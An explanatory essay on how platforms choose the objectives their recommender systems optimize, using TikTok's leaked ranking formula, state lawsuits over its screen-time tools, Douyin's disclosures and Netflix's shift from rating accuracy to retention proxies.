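# Choosing what platform algorithms optimize, and how much control the choice gives their owners

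## What does a platform owner decide by choosing a metric?

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items, such as posts, videos or films, for each user. Facebook, YouTube, TikTok, Netflix and X all depend on such systems, and a large platform usually runs several, with separate ones for the main feed, the sidebar and the advertisements. Engineers once wrote most of the ranking rules themselves. Machine learning software now does much of that work by finding patterns in what people clicked, watched and skipped, and using them to estimate what each person will do next. The owner still has to choose the objective, the quantity that engineers build the ranking system to maximize, which might be clicks, hours of viewing, answers to a survey, or some mixture. Researchers disagree about how much control this choice gives the owner over the system and its effects on people.

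The objective is seldom the intended outcome, which is what the owner says or believes the system should bring about, apart from any measurement of it. A company may want viewers to feel that they spent their evening well, but logs don't record that feeling, so engineers use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for an outcome that is hard to measure. Watch time is a common proxy for satisfaction. A metric is any measured quantity that people use to judge or train the system. Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022) point out in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* that most metrics are proxies.

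Much of what follows concerns two kinds of metric, engagement and retention. Engagement is behaviour that the platform records during normal use, such as clicks, likes, comments, shares and viewing time. Retention is whether users come back, or keep their subscription, after a set period. Users who are heavily engaged one day can still leave within a month.

### From billions of items to one screen

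Scoring every item for every user each time the app opens would take too much computation, so engineers narrow the pool in steps. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), a guide for platforms and lawmakers, describes four. Moderation removes whatever breaks the platform's rules. Candidate generation makes a fast, rough cut from a pool that can run to billions of items, typically leaving a few hundred to a few thousand, according to Stray and colleagues. Ranking scores each of these candidates. Re-ranking then adjusts the order of the list as a whole, often so that one creator or topic doesn't fill the screen. *E2E-GRec* (2025) also lists fairness and monetization among companies' aims at this step.

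Most of the personalization happens during ranking. For one user and one video, models estimate the chance that the user will click, watch to the end, leave a comment and so on. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (2023) summarizes the method as predicting from how people similar to this user engaged with posts similar to this post. The predictions rely mainly on past behaviour, because platforms have so much data on it. They are poor guides to any one person. On most platforms, people engage with fewer than 1% of the posts the system recommends, and on TikTok with a little over 5%. But across millions of people, the predictions are accurate enough to pick out which posts will do well. A formula called a value model then multiplies each predicted reaction by a weight and adds up the results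 to give each item one score.

Facebook's engineers used to set much of the feed's ranking by hand. In 2010 the feed ran on a formula called EdgeRank. Engineers wrote the rule for how close a user was to whoever had posted, and decided how much a photo should count compared with text. The machine-learning system that replaced EdgeRank has no manual setting for photos. It learns from each user's behaviour whether they prefer, say, photos or events. Engineers kept control of how much each type of reaction counts, such as a comment compared with a like.

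X says it has gone further. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*, a trade-press report on the code X released in January 2026, reports the company's claim to have removed "every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". The documentation, xAI's *X algorithm*, makes the same claim but then describes the final score as a weighted combination of predicted engagements. Somebody therefore still has to choose the weights or set up a procedure that does.

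### Label, weights and launch metric

The intended outcome, and even retention, can't be measured soon enough to train the system on directly. A model choosing the next video needs feedback on that video, and a user who leaves in March gives no sign of which item in January drove them away. *Ranking by engagement* (2023), an essay on how platforms make these decisions, says that nobody can directly observe what one item contributes to a user's retention, and that companies can only infer it from experiments. Owners therefore choose an objective in three places, with fast measures for training and slower ones for judging the outcome.

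Suppose the owner of an app for short videos wants people to learn practical skills from it. The engineers first choose the label, the recorded answer that a model trains to predict. If the label is whether the user watched a video to the end, a ten-second clip has an advantage over a twenty-minute lesson because it is easier to finish. If the label is minutes watched, the lesson probably has the advantage. The model can work correctly with either label, but the feeds will differ. A real example is the Disney+ homepage, where the ranking model in *DRanker* (2026) predicts both whether a viewer will engage with a title and for how long.

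The owner next decides how much weight to give each predicted reaction. Suppose the imaginary app predicts two things, whether a user will finish a video and whether they will save it for later. For a certain user, a prank clip has a 60% chance of being finished and a 1% chance of being saved, while a lesson on fixing a tap has a 30% chance of being finished and a 10% chance of being saved. If both reactions carry a weight of 1, the prank scores 0.61 and the lesson 0.40. If the owner raises the weight on saves to 10, the prank scores 0.70 and the lesson 1.30. The lesson now ranks first, even though the predictions haven't changed.

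Real formulas have many more terms, and engineers can't work out their consequences on paper. *Baseline and Incremental* (2026) used live traffic to test each of six terms in the formula behind Instagram's feed, because a term's effect depends on the other terms and on how users respond.

Such a trial is an A/B test, an experiment that gives randomly chosen users a changed system and compares them with the rest. Whoever decides on launches uses the top-level metric, a company-wide measure, to judge whether a change to the ranking system should go live. Say the imaginary app tries the heavier weight on saves for a month. Viewing time falls by 2%, and retention, the share of users who return the following month, rises by half a percent. The new feed goes to everyone if the top-level metric is retention, but is dropped if the metric is viewing time.

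The top-level metric has a wider reach than the other two because engineers also use it to judge changes that nobody thinks of as changes to the objective. *RankMixer* (2025) describes replacing the core of a feed's ranking model of 16 million parameters with one of a billion. Engineers judged this largely technical upgrade by the average number of days people used the app, which stood in for growth in daily users, and by total time spent in the app. They also counted likes, comments and finished videos. Over hundreds of such launches, the system will lean toward whatever the launch metric rewards, even if no one revisits the labels.

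Platform leaders seem to want fairly similar things from that metric. According to *Ranking by engagement*, they care most about long-run retention, which they track through counts of daily active users, and would give up a good deal of engagement to get it. Individual teams often get engagement targets anyway, mainly because engagement is easier to measure. A test on Kuaishou, a Chinese video app with more than 400 million daily users, illustrates how hard it is to measure effects on retention. In *SWIM* (2026), a new re-ranking method ran for seven days on 5% of the app's traffic. Time on the app rose by 0.351% (95% confidence interval 0.27% to 0.42%), and the retention measure rose by 0.048% (0.01% to 0.09%). Even with roughly twenty million people in the test, the interval for retention only just excluded zero.

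Instagram's engineers responded to this sort of problem by picking another proxy. For five of the six terms in *Baseline and Incremental*, they looked first at how often people opened the app, which they considered the best available proxy for daily active users and the hardest figure to inflate by reordering posts. That choice is sensible, but it leaves the company's top measure two steps away from anything a user would call a benefit. Short tests can also mislead. Narayanan cites a finding at Facebook that more notifications raised engagement in the short term but lowered it over a year, so a week-long test would have supported sending more.

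Outsiders can see very little of this choice. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish the main parameters of their recommender systems. When Moehring and colleagues reviewed these disclosures in 2025, they found long lists of input data, less information about the predictions, and none about the metrics companies use to evaluate the design.

### Why the objective might be the main lever

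One argument holds that the objective is the owner's main means of control because learning has replaced many decisions engineers once made by hand. Once a model has learned from billions of records, no engineer can edit its predictions about what a particular person will watch. But people still choose the label the model learns to predict, the weights that determine how its predictions affect the feed, and the metric used to decide whether to keep the model. If any of these changes, the system will adjust to the new target for every user at once, without anyone having to specify how. On this view, the owner makes one large decision instead of thousands of small ones, and may have more control as a result. Stray and colleagues lend this some support, since they think the people who define the metrics have considerable influence over what a recommender ultimately does.

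In some recent systems, people choose the goal and software tunes the weights. At Pinterest, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) now tunes the weights for advertisements, and people define the reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Ranking Utility Tuning in the Ad Recommender System* (2025) reports that when engineers removed the estimated value to users from that reward and left only estimated revenue, the live results showed a trade-off between revenue and user satisfaction. In *AgenticRecTune* (2026), agents based on large language models tune the weights that combine the predictions, and they reportedly found interactions between settings that engineers had missed.

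*Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (2026) sets out the general scheme as two nested problems. A ranking model with internal parameters θ trains to maximize a proxy reward. Around it sits a set of choices Φ, such as the structure of the network and the rule for updating it, and the task is to find

Φ* = arg max M(θ*(Φ)), subject to G(Φ) ≤ C.

Here θ*(Φ) is the model produced by training under the choices Φ, M is the "north star" metrics that the company really cares about, and G(Φ) ≤ C keeps costs such as training within a limit. According to the paper, a model can get better at a badly defined reward while users become less satisfied. Human researchers traditionally searched over Φ. In the paper, an agent does that too, which leaves M as the obvious place for a person to intervene.

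This is why feeds interest people who worry about gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence as automated systems take over work that people used to do. In feeds, automated systems have already taken over this work at scale. Kuaishou's users, for example, average more than two hours a day on the app. If an owner can steer such a system well enough by setting its goal, then delegating the rest gives up less influence than one might fear. But people could keep the formal right to choose the goal and still have little say in what happens, if that choice only weakly affects what the system does.

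Informed observers disagree about how much control companies have over their algorithms. Narayanan thinks that engineers have very little control over the effects. Laura Edelson, Frances Haugen (who leaked Facebook's internal documents in 2021) and Damon McCoy, in an essay also written for the Knight First Amendment Institute, reply in effect that companies like to present their feeds as uncontrollable because this lets them take credit for good results and avoid blame for bad ones. These positions don't obviously conflict, since a company can fail to get the effects it wants and still be responsible for having built the algorithm. The evidence can't settle much until the different meanings of "control" are separated.

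### Effect, aim and freedom

The effect test is whether changing the objective changes results. A trial in *Weight Coding* (2026) clearly passes. Engineers edited a model that retrieves posts for Pinterest so that it would do better on all types of engagement combined. Close-ups, where a user opens a post for a better look, dominated the data, so in practice the edits favoured them. Six versions were each tested on around ten million users for about a week. The rate of close-ups rose in all six, though saves sometimes fell. The versions that had gained most on the offline measure also gained most with real users (correlation 0.97).

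An objective passes the aim test if it produces the results its owner intended. Suppose the owner of the practical-skills app chooses saves as the proxy for learning. Saves double within a month, but people are saving repair videos and workout plans by the dozen and never opening them again. Optimizing for saves had a large effect but produced none of the learning the owner wanted. Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once it becomes a target, suggests that such failures will be common.

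The freedom test is whether the owner could have chosen otherwise. Suppose the same owner now wants to rank by a quiz that shows what people remember a week later. The quiz works, but viewing time drops by a third, and the app makes its money from advertisements sold by the view. If the change would bankrupt the company, the owner was free to choose the metric only in a formal sense. If it would only reduce profit, the owner could have made the change but preferred not to. Most real cases probably fall between these two, and telling them apart takes evidence about what the alternative would have cost the company.

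## How does a chosen objective become a feed, and what did TikTok's leaked document show?

Evidence about what an owner chose, and what it would have lost by choosing differently, mostly stays inside the company. TikTok is a partial exception. In December 2021 the New York Times reported on a leaked training document that gave a simplified version of TikTok's ranking formula. Since 2024, lawsuits by American states have revealed internal messages about what TikTok's staff measured and why.

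### From predictions to a score

The value model has much the same shape at most large platforms. For a user u and an item i,

score(u, i) = w₁ × p₁(u, i) + w₂ × p₂(u, i) + … + wₙ × pₙ(u, i).

Each p is a trained model's prediction about one reaction, and each w is the weight people have chosen for that reaction. The predictions differ for each pair of user and item, but in the simplest version the same few weights apply to everyone.

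The software recomputes the scores each time someone opens the app, so an owner who changes a weight can change the feed almost at once. Changing a label takes longer, because engineers have to train a model to predict the new reaction, and they can only do that if the platform has recorded that reaction.

### "TikTok Algo 101"

Engineers in Beijing wrote "TikTok Algo 101" to explain the app's recommendations to colleagues without technical training. One employee was disturbed by the app's tendency to push people toward sad videos that could encourage self-harm, and leaked the document to the New York Times. Its columnist Ben Smith, in *How TikTok reads your mind*, described it and quoted parts of it. A TikTok spokesperson confirmed that it was genuine. The newspaper didn't publish a copy, though, and the technology site Gizmodo couldn't find one, so later accounts depend on what Smith chose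 to report. The formula runs:

P_like × V_like + P_comment × V_comment + E_playtime × V_playtime + P_play × V_play

The Times report did not define these terms. *What Makes TikTok Tick*, an explainer on the site of the education company DeepLearning.AI, offers the likeliest reading, in which P stands for "predicted", E for "estimated" and V for "value". P_like is then the chance that this user will like this video, P_comment the chance that they will comment, and P_play the chance that they will play it. E_playtime is the time they are expected to spend watching, and presumably has a different letter because it is an amount rather than a probability. A model learns all four from data. The four V terms are weights that express how much the company values a like, a comment, time spent watching and a play.

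Gizmodo instead took the formula's first terms to be the number of likes and comments a video already has. That seems wrong, because those counts are the same for everyone and would give every user much the same ranking, while TikTok's feed is known for being personalized. Better evidence came in 2025 from Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, which has the same parent company, ByteDance. According to China's Next Wave's *Douyin’s Algorithm Transparency Drive* (2025), Douyin's published formula explicitly follows the P-times-V pattern, multiplying the predicted probability of a user's action by a value weight for that action.

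The meaning of P_play is unclear. Videos in TikTok's feed start automatically, so a "play" may count only if the user watches past some cut-off, but the published quotations don't include one.

### What one weight can do

Two hypothetical videos compete for the top place in one person's feed. The weights are 10 for a like, 20 for a comment, 0.1 for each second of playtime and 1 for a play.

| Reaction | Weight | Prediction for A | Points for A | Prediction for B | Points for B |
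|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 10 | 0.10 | 1.0 | 0.04 | 0.4 |
| Comment | 20 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 1.0 |
| Playtime | 0.1 per second | 20 seconds | 2.0 | 12 seconds | 1.2 |
| Play | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Total | | | 4.1 | | 3.5 |

Video A goes first. Now the owner decides that conversation matters more and raises the weight on comments to 60. The predictions stay the same, but comments now add 0.6 points to A's score and 3.0 to B's, so B goes first with 5.5 points to A's 4.5.

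Likes and playtime together give A a 1.4-point advantage, while each unit of comment weight gives B 0.04 points more than A. The two videos therefore tie when the comment weight is 1.4 ÷ 0.04 = 35. Raising the weight from 20 to 34 leaves A ahead, but raising it from 34 to 36 puts B ahead. A real feed has many such pairs, each with its own weight at which the order reverses.

Only the ratios between the weights affect the order of the feed. If the owner multiplied all four weights by ten, every score would rise tenfold and the order would stay the same. If a comment earns 20 points and a second of viewing earns 0.1, one comment counts as much as 200 seconds of viewing. At 60 points, it counts as much as 600 seconds. Few people have a considered opinion on which is right, but someone at the company has to choose a number.

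The size of a weight also doesn't show how much a reaction counts. Playtime has the smallest weight in the table but supplies almost half of A's score, because it is measured in seconds, which are larger numbers than probabilities. The weight on plays doesn't affect the order, because both videos have the same chance of being played. If the model had predicted a 3% chance of a comment for both videos, no comment weight would have put B ahead. An owner can use weights to change the order only where the models predict a difference between videos. Inferring priorities from published weights, such as those in ranking code, therefore also requires knowing how the predictions vary.

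The arithmetic also leaves out what the comments are like. Video B may draw more comments because it is helpful or because it is infuriating, and a single P_comment term scores it the same way in either case.

### Daily users as the "ultimate goal"

The scores served what Smith reported was the company's "ultimate goal" of adding daily active users, the people who open the app on a given day. To reach that goal, the company had chosen to optimize two closely related measures, retention and time spent. *What Makes TikTok Tick* describes a flowchart in the document in which these measures determine daily use. Interactions such as likes and comments drive both measures, and so does the quality of the videos, which the engineers judged by how often creators upload and whether they can make money.

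The objective was thus a chain of proxies. The model predicts a like, the like is taken as a sign that the user will stay and return, and returning users add to the daily count. Each link is a guess about cause and effect, though experiments can check some of them. As reported, no step measured whether people were glad of the time they had spent, and even "quality" was defined by the creator's output and income.

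Smith also listed four main goals for the algorithm: "user value", "long-term user value", "creator value" and "platform value". The company may have meant these as a broader objective, but the published accounts give no definition of user value apart from the behaviour in the formula, and no rule for resolving conflicts between goals, such as long-term user value and platform value. Without such a rule, the four goals put little limit on the choice of weights. Retention and time spent are much more specific, because an A/B test can show whether a change raised them.

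The basic formula scores each video separately, so a person who enjoys cooking clips could get forty in a row. The engineers wrote that such a user "would quickly get bored and close the app", according to The Verge Today's *Tiktok algorithm explained leak how it works* (2021). One remedy was a "forced recommendation" of something new. Popular Science's *A look inside TikTok’s seemingly all-knowing algorithm* mentions two more proposals: a daily limit on videos with the same tag and a boost for creators whose work the user seems to like.

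Another correction dealt with creators who ask viewers to like their videos. Once likes earn points, creators have a reason to ask for them, and a like given on request is weaker evidence that the viewer enjoyed the video. This is a small example of Goodhart's law. TikTok's engineers responded by penalizing such videos. People often respond to a gamed measure by writing a rule against the particular trick, and the engineers still had to do so even with machine learning.

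All these corrections serve the goal at the top of the flowchart. The engineers wanted variety because bored people leave, so they have no such reason to intervene when someone would happily watch a narrow feed for hours. A company that wanted well-informed or well-rested users might adopt some of the same rules but would set different limits.

### What the document leaves open

The engineers warned that their equation was "highly simplified" and that the real one was "much more complicated", although they said the logic was the same. The published formula has letters where the weights should be, so readers can't tell from it whether TikTok in 2021 gave most weight to viewing time and little to likes, or the reverse. They also can't tell who set the weights, how often the weights changed, or what the extra terms in the real equation were.

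Earlier in 2021 the Wall Street Journal had tried to find this out from the outside by setting up more than 100 automated accounts, each with a fake age, location and set of interests. TikTok's system identified most of those interests in less than two hours. The reporters concluded that time spent on a video, repeat viewings and pauses most affected what the system recommended. TikTok objected that real people have more varied interests than bots.

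The test is also hard to use as evidence about the objective, because it shows which behaviour changes later recommendations, and behaviour can do that merely by improving the predictions. If lingering on a video is the best available clue that a person will like similar ones, watch time will shape the feed heavily even when the weight on playtime is small. TikTok's public explanation does not distinguish a behaviour's influence on predictions from its weight in the objective. Tubefilter (2020) reported the company as saying that finishing a longer video "would receive greater weight" than the viewer and creator being in the same country. Being in the same country isn't a reaction that an objective could reward, so "weight" here must mean influence on the prediction, and the statement gives no value for V_playtime.

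Narayanan points to a more indirect clue in his essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Videos under 15 seconds continued to dominate TikTok after the company dropped its limit on length. He suggests this may be because finishing a video counted for a lot.

TikTok staff also bypassed the formula by picking certain videos and pushing them into users' feeds until the videos reached a set number of views, a practice they called "heating". According to an internal document obtained by Forbes and summarized in The Media Leader's *TikTok accused of undisclosed post-boosting*, heated videos accounted for around 1–2% of daily views. The share is small, but staff could give those views to whomever they liked, including brands the company wanted to attract.

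Experts who looked at the leaked material were mostly struck by how ordinary it was. Julian McAuley, a computer scientist at the University of California San Diego who reviewed the document for the Times, called the engine "totally reasonable, but traditional stuff" (quoted in FlowingData's *TikTok algorithms work because of a lot of data*, 2021). He attributed TikTok's advantage to huge amounts of data, very engaged users, and a setting in which people accept whatever the software picks. In *The suprisingly familiar character of the TikTok algorithm*, Carrigan (2021) wrote that a few weeks on the app had convinced him it was radically different from Facebook and Twitter, but that he changed his mind after reading about the document. Narayanan also called TikTok's algorithm "a standard recommender system" in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *TikTok's Secret Sauce*.

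By Narayanan's rough calculation, someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years, watching 20-second videos and skipping half, gives the app data on over half a million videos. A rival that copied the formula, and even the weights, could still end up with a much worse feed because its predictions would be worse. So TikTok's success is not good evidence for the power of its objective. Other platforms used similar formulas to pursue similar measures, and TikTok seems to have stood out because its models could learn more about each viewer.

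### How TikTok judged its screen-time tools

The leaked document was a lesson for new colleagues, but court filings show how employees used the same measures when making decisions. Fourteen state attorneys general investigated TikTok for more than two years and sued it in October 2024, alleging that the company had designed the app to addict young people. The states blacked out the internal material in their complaints, but reporters at Kentucky Public Radio found that they could read the hidden text in Kentucky's complaint by copying and pasting it. Allyn, Goodman and Kerr (2024) described that text in *States probed TikTok for years. Here are the documents the app tried*. A judge sealed the complaint soon afterwards.

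TikTok built a tool that by default prompted teenagers once they had used the app for 60 minutes in a day. In tests, their average use fell from about 108.5 minutes a day to about 107, a drop of 1.4%. If the aim was to get teenagers off the app within an hour, the tool failed. According to the filing, TikTok measured the tool's success by how it was "improving public trust in the TikTok platform via media coverage", and did not revisit the issue. A project manager said, "Our goal is not to reduce the time spent." Another employee said the goal was to contribute to daily active users and retention.

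TikTok also showed videos that urged people to take a break from scrolling. One executive called them "useful in a good talking point" with policymakers but "not altogether effective".

TikTok's spokesman, Alex Haurek, said that the complaint "cherry-picks misleading quotes" and takes outdated documents out of context. He pointed to default screen-time limits and other safeguards that the company had introduced voluntarily. His objection is partly fair. Lawyers for the states picked these passages, a chat message from one employee is not company policy, and a small effect doesn't prove that nobody wanted a large one. But the test result is harder to explain away than a remark, and the stated goal matches "TikTok Algo 101", which reached the public separately and was not selected by prosecutors.

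Other passages suggest why time on the app was a poor guide to what was good for young users. An internal document from 2019 noted that "across most engagement metrics, the younger the user, the better the performance." Another acknowledged that minors "do not have executive function to control their screen time". So most engagement metrics looked best among the users least able to stop, and an analyst who saw only those metrics could have mistaken a lack of self-control for satisfaction.

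In a later filing, *Complaint; Summons* (2025), the Hawai‘i Attorney General alleges that TikTok monitors time on the app "down to the minute" and strictly limits any change that could reduce it, including safety changes. If that is accurate, time spent was both a target for the ranking system and a reason to reject proposed changes to the app. A prompt that reduces use by a minute and a half a day might get past such a limit where a stronger one would not. That is an inference, and the state has yet to prove that the limits exist.

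A judge in North Carolina's case unsealed a video of internal TikTok meetings in August 2025. The meetings took place several years earlier, according to PetaPixel's *Newly Unsealed Videos Shows TikTok Staff Worrying That App Keeps Young Users* (2025). In the video, an employee, Ally Mann, says that "we obviously wanted people to spend as much time as possible on TikTok", and adds that this can conflict with what is best for their mental health.

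The filings also describe a case where the aim test gives a fairly clear answer. On TikTok LIVE, the app's live-streaming feature, viewers buy virtual gifts for streamers, who can exchange them for money, and TikTok keeps a share. The Hawai‘i complaint quotes employees who wrote that the recommendation algorithm for live streams "prefers feeds with gifts, so [it] incentivizes sexual content". Staff also explained internally that paid sexual content did well by most of the business's measures of success and rose in the rankings "because Algo prioritizes engagement". Allyn and colleagues report that TikTok's own inquiry found that users had sent a million gifts to minors in such exchanges in a single month. One official concluded that the content with the highest engagement "may not be the content we want on our platform".

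Rewarding gifts and engagement was enough to make the ranking system promote sexual content without anyone requesting it, because the models would find whatever brought in gifts and engagement. Whether the company was as unhappy with the result as that official suggests is disputed. The Hawai‘i complaint cites 2021 planning documents with a target of $750,000 a day in LIVE revenue, along with a plan to reduce the rate at which TikTok banned live streamers. An owner who learns what a metric rewards and keeps using it has chosen that result, even if it was an accident at first.

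The company could apparently intervene in the ranking when it disliked what the feed was showing. An internal report described a high volume of "not attractive subjects" in the main feed as a problem, and Kentucky's investigators also allege that TikTok then changed the algorithm to show fewer of them. If true, this is evidence that TikTok's managers could do more than watch what their metrics produced.

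### Evidence since 2025

Much of the internal material in these lawsuits dates from 2019 to 2023. The fullest recent account of a ByteDance ranking system is about Douyin. On 30 March 2025, Douyin's president, Han Shangyou, announced a website that explains how the app predicts behaviour (TechNode, *ByteDance's Douyin reveals algorithm amid government push to tackle online platform issues*, 2025).

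According to Douyin, when most videos lasted 15 seconds, its system mainly optimized the completion rate, the share of viewers who watched to the end. As longer videos, lessons and video diaries appeared, the company decided that one or two measures were no longer enough and adopted a formula with many objectives. China's Next Wave lists likes, dislikes, follows, shares, comments and opening the comment section among the actions the system now uses. The system also tracks whether people return to a saved video or search for related material afterwards.

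On paper, those slower signals improve on the four terms of 2021. The imaginary skills app failed because people saved repair videos and never opened them again, and a model that predicts return visits would distinguish the videos people go back to from those they only save. Douyin describes the total as the value a user would gain from watching, but the system still adds up predicted behaviour, using weights set by the company. Douyin says the system finds statistical links between behaviour and features of the content without understanding the content.

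Douyin published this under pressure from regulators, so it had reasons to present its system as balanced. In May 2025, Douyin and other Chinese platforms began to overhaul their algorithms after the national internet regulator campaigned against feeds that narrow what people see (Dou, 2025, *Douyin, Xiaohongshu, Other Platforms Tweak Algorithms as China Cracks Down on Info*). In August, Beijing's internet regulator ordered platforms to publish the objectives of their algorithms and the principles behind them (MLex, 2025, *Chinese Internet regulator in Beijing tells platforms to disclose algorithm rules*). A published list of objectives gives outsiders more than they had in 2021, but without the weights it leaves open the same question as the leaked formula.

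It is uncertain how far this applies to TikTok. "TikTok Algo 101" suggested that the two apps used similar recommenders, and the Hawai‘i attorney general alleges that they share staff and some basic technology. But TikTok's American business has since changed owners, and even apps with identical prediction models can weight the predictions differently. Those weights are the easiest part of the system to change.

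## Why did Netflix stop optimizing the accuracy of predicted ratings?

In 2006 Netflix, which then mainly rented out DVDs by post, offered $1 million to anyone who could predict its customers' star ratings 10% more accurately than its own system, Cinematch. A team won this contest, the Netflix Prize, in 2009, but Netflix never put the full winning system into use. By then it was also streaming films, and its engineers had come to see predicting ratings as a small part of recommending films.

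### The Netflix Prize

The contest measured accuracy by root mean squared error, which is the square root of the average squared gap between predicted and actual ratings. Suppose a system predicts 4, 3 and 3 stars for three films, and the customer gives them 5, 3 and 1. The misses are 1, 0 and 2 stars, and their squares are 1, 0 and 4. The squares average about 1.67, so the error is about 1.29. A system that missed by exactly one star every time would have the same average miss but an error of 1.00, because squaring gives larger misses more weight.

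Cinematch had a prediction error of 0.9525, and the winner had to reach 0.8572 or less. In a two-part blog post, *Netflix Recommendations*, Netflix engineers Amatriain and Basilico (2012) described this error as a "proxy question" that was easier to evaluate than the recommendations themselves.

A year into the contest, a team called Korbell had cut the error by 8.43% with a combination of 107 algorithms, after more than 2,000 hours of work. Netflix's engineers picked the two best. Matrix factorization, which describes each film and each customer by a short list of numbers learned from past ratings, had an error of 0.8914 on its own. The other, a type of neural network called a restricted Boltzmann machine, had an error of 0.8990. A simple blend of the two had an error of 0.88, which was 7.6% better than Cinematch. Netflix put both into production after its engineers adapted them to handle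 more than 5 billion ratings instead of the contest's 100 million.

The winners needed two more years and a blend of hundreds of models to reach the prize threshold. Netflix tested some of the new methods on past data and decided that the extra accuracy didn't seem worth the engineering effort. Going from the two-model blend to the prize threshold would have reduced the error by only about 0.02 stars. The engineering effort would have been a reason not to use the full system even if ratings had still been the right target. Amatriain and Basilico gave a second reason, that Netflix's idea of a good recommendation had changed.

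### From one number to a page of choices

Predicted ratings suited the DVD business fairly well. Customers picked films days or weeks before watching them, and did so carefully because exchanging a disc took more than a day. Netflix couldn't see what happened after the disc arrived. According to *The Netflix Recommender System* (Gomez-Uribe and Hunt, 2015), written by two Netflix executives, a star rating was the main sign that a customer had watched the film.

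Netflix launched streaming in 2007. Streaming customers wanted something to watch right away and could try several titles before settling on one. Netflix could now record whether they finished a film, when and on what device they watched, and which recommendations they passed over.

These records also made it easier to see that people's ratings could differ from what they chose to watch. Someone might honestly give five stars to a documentary about a famine and three to a sitcom, then come home tired and choose the sitcom. A system that ranks by predicted stars would put the documentary first every evening, while predicting both ratings correctly. In the second part of their post, Amatriain and Basilico warned that ranking by predicted rating can leave out titles that people want to watch but wouldn't rate highly.

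Even for someone who always watches what they rate highest, a smaller prediction error doesn't guarantee a better list. Suppose a viewer would give film A five stars and film B four. One model predicts 4.4 for A and 4.5 for B, a root mean squared error of about 0.55. Another predicts 4 and 3, an error of 1.00. The first model is much more accurate but ranks the wrong film first. Root mean squared error also counts an error on a film nobody would be shown as heavily as an equal error on a film at the top of the page.

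Gomez-Uribe and Hunt report that Netflix's consumer research suggested a typical member lost interest after 60 to 90 seconds of choosing, having looked at 10 to 20 titles. The homepage had about 40 rows with up to 75 videos in each, so members ignored most of it, and the titles at the top mattered a great deal. Several people often shared an account, and one person's mood changed from day to day. Ten dark thrillers with excellent predicted ratings could therefore make a worse page than a mixture.

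The engineers couldn't rely on intuition to design such a page either. They compared two sets of recommendations for people who had watched the political drama *House of Cards*. One set looked more relevant and included the original British series, but the other, which leaned more towards popular titles, did better in an A/B test.

### Why retention was hard to use

By 2012 Netflix's stated business objective was to maximize members' satisfaction and the share who kept their subscriptions from month to month. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt reasoned that because all of Netflix's revenue came from monthly fees and members could cancel easily at any time, raising revenue by improving the product was "fairly equivalent" to giving members more value. The argument is reasonable, but people can keep a subscription out of habit or forgetfulness, and they can leave a service they like because they lost their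 job.

The same paper put monthly churn, the share of subscribers lost each month, in the low single digits. Much of that came from failed payments. Years of work on personalization had reduced churn by several percentage points, and the two executives thought that personalization and recommendations together saved Netflix more than $1 billion a year. They didn't show how they reached that figure, so it is best treated as the company's own estimate.

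*The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2025) models Netflix viewing data and estimates that replacing the current system with matrix factorization, a kind of algorithm that did well in the Netflix Prize, would reduce engagement by 4%. Ranking by popularity would reduce it by 12%. Matrix factorization would therefore keep about two-thirds of the current system's advantage over a popularity list. Because the estimate compares algorithms, it doesn't isolate what Netflix gained by changing what it optimized.

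Low churn is good for a business but makes retention a hard measure to work with. If each group in an A/B test has n members and a share p of them stay, the standard deviation of the difference between the two groups is

√(2p(1 − p)/n).

Gomez-Uribe and Hunt treated a difference as real if it was at least 1.96 times this figure. When half the members stay, detecting a difference of 0.1 percentage points takes about 2 million members in each group. At 97% retention, which is closer to what Netflix's churn implies, it takes about 220,000. But few changes to a ranking algorithm can raise retention by 0.1 points from that level, because that means keeping one in thirty of the people who would otherwise leave, some of whom leave only because a payment failed. Netflix typically tested 5 to 10 variants at once and ran its tests for two to six months.

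Netflix therefore used viewing time as a stand-in for retention. Its engineers had observed that changes which increased viewing time tended to improve retention too, so they judged new algorithms by both. They often decided based on viewing time, because many changes increased it without affecting retention enough to detect.

The engineers even used viewing to check retention results. When a test showed better retention but no increase in viewing, they tended to assume that the result was chance and ran the test again. The gain usually disappeared, which supports their suspicion. But the rule makes it harder to adopt a change that leaves people more satisfied without getting them to watch more, because such a change would have to improve retention in two tests instead of one.

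Counting hours of viewing also gave far too much credit to series. A film might take one evening and a series with 60 hour-long episodes several weeks, even though the member had made a single choice in each case. Counting different titles instead seemed to favour films too much. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt listed this as an open problem. Other measures were no easier to interpret. If members took longer to start watching, they might be struggling to find anything or choosing better.

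### Designing a substitute

Netflix's engineers have since spent much of their effort on the substitute measure that the system optimizes. Justin Basilico, who co-wrote the 2012 post, told the podcast Recsperts that "the metric is part of the recommendation system." In *Recommending for Long-Term Member Satisfaction at Netflix*, Pan, Tang and colleagues (2024) called retention the company's "north star" but said that optimizing for it alone was impractical. They instead trained the system on a proxy reward, a score calculated from what a member does with a recommended title. A simple version might combine whether the member played it, finished it and gave it a thumbs-up.

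Clicks would be easier to use, but a system that optimizes too heavily for them can promote clickbait. Finishing a series is probably better evidence of satisfaction, but it can take weeks, and a system that waited that long would be out of date on new releases. Netflix instead predicted the missing reactions from the ones it already had. If a member watches a few minutes of a show, one model estimates whether they will finish it, and that estimate goes into the reward that trains another model.

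Engineers refine the reward by repeatedly guessing which behaviour reflects lasting satisfaction, writing a new reward, training the system on it and running an A/B test. Pan and colleagues report that improved models often scored higher on past data but had no effect, or a negative one, on real members. They usually attributed this to the reward, and after they adjusted it, the same improvement could have a positive effect.

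Netflix runs thousands of experiments a year, and its teams also need proxies for launch decisions: early measures that predict the north star. They can use past tests to find these measures, but the results can mislead them. If a test group happens to contain more keen viewers, both its viewing and its retention will look better, even if the change did nothing. Over many small tests, these chance differences can make the two measures seem more closely linked than they are. *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments* (2024) describes a correction for this that Netflix uses when it builds proxy metrics.

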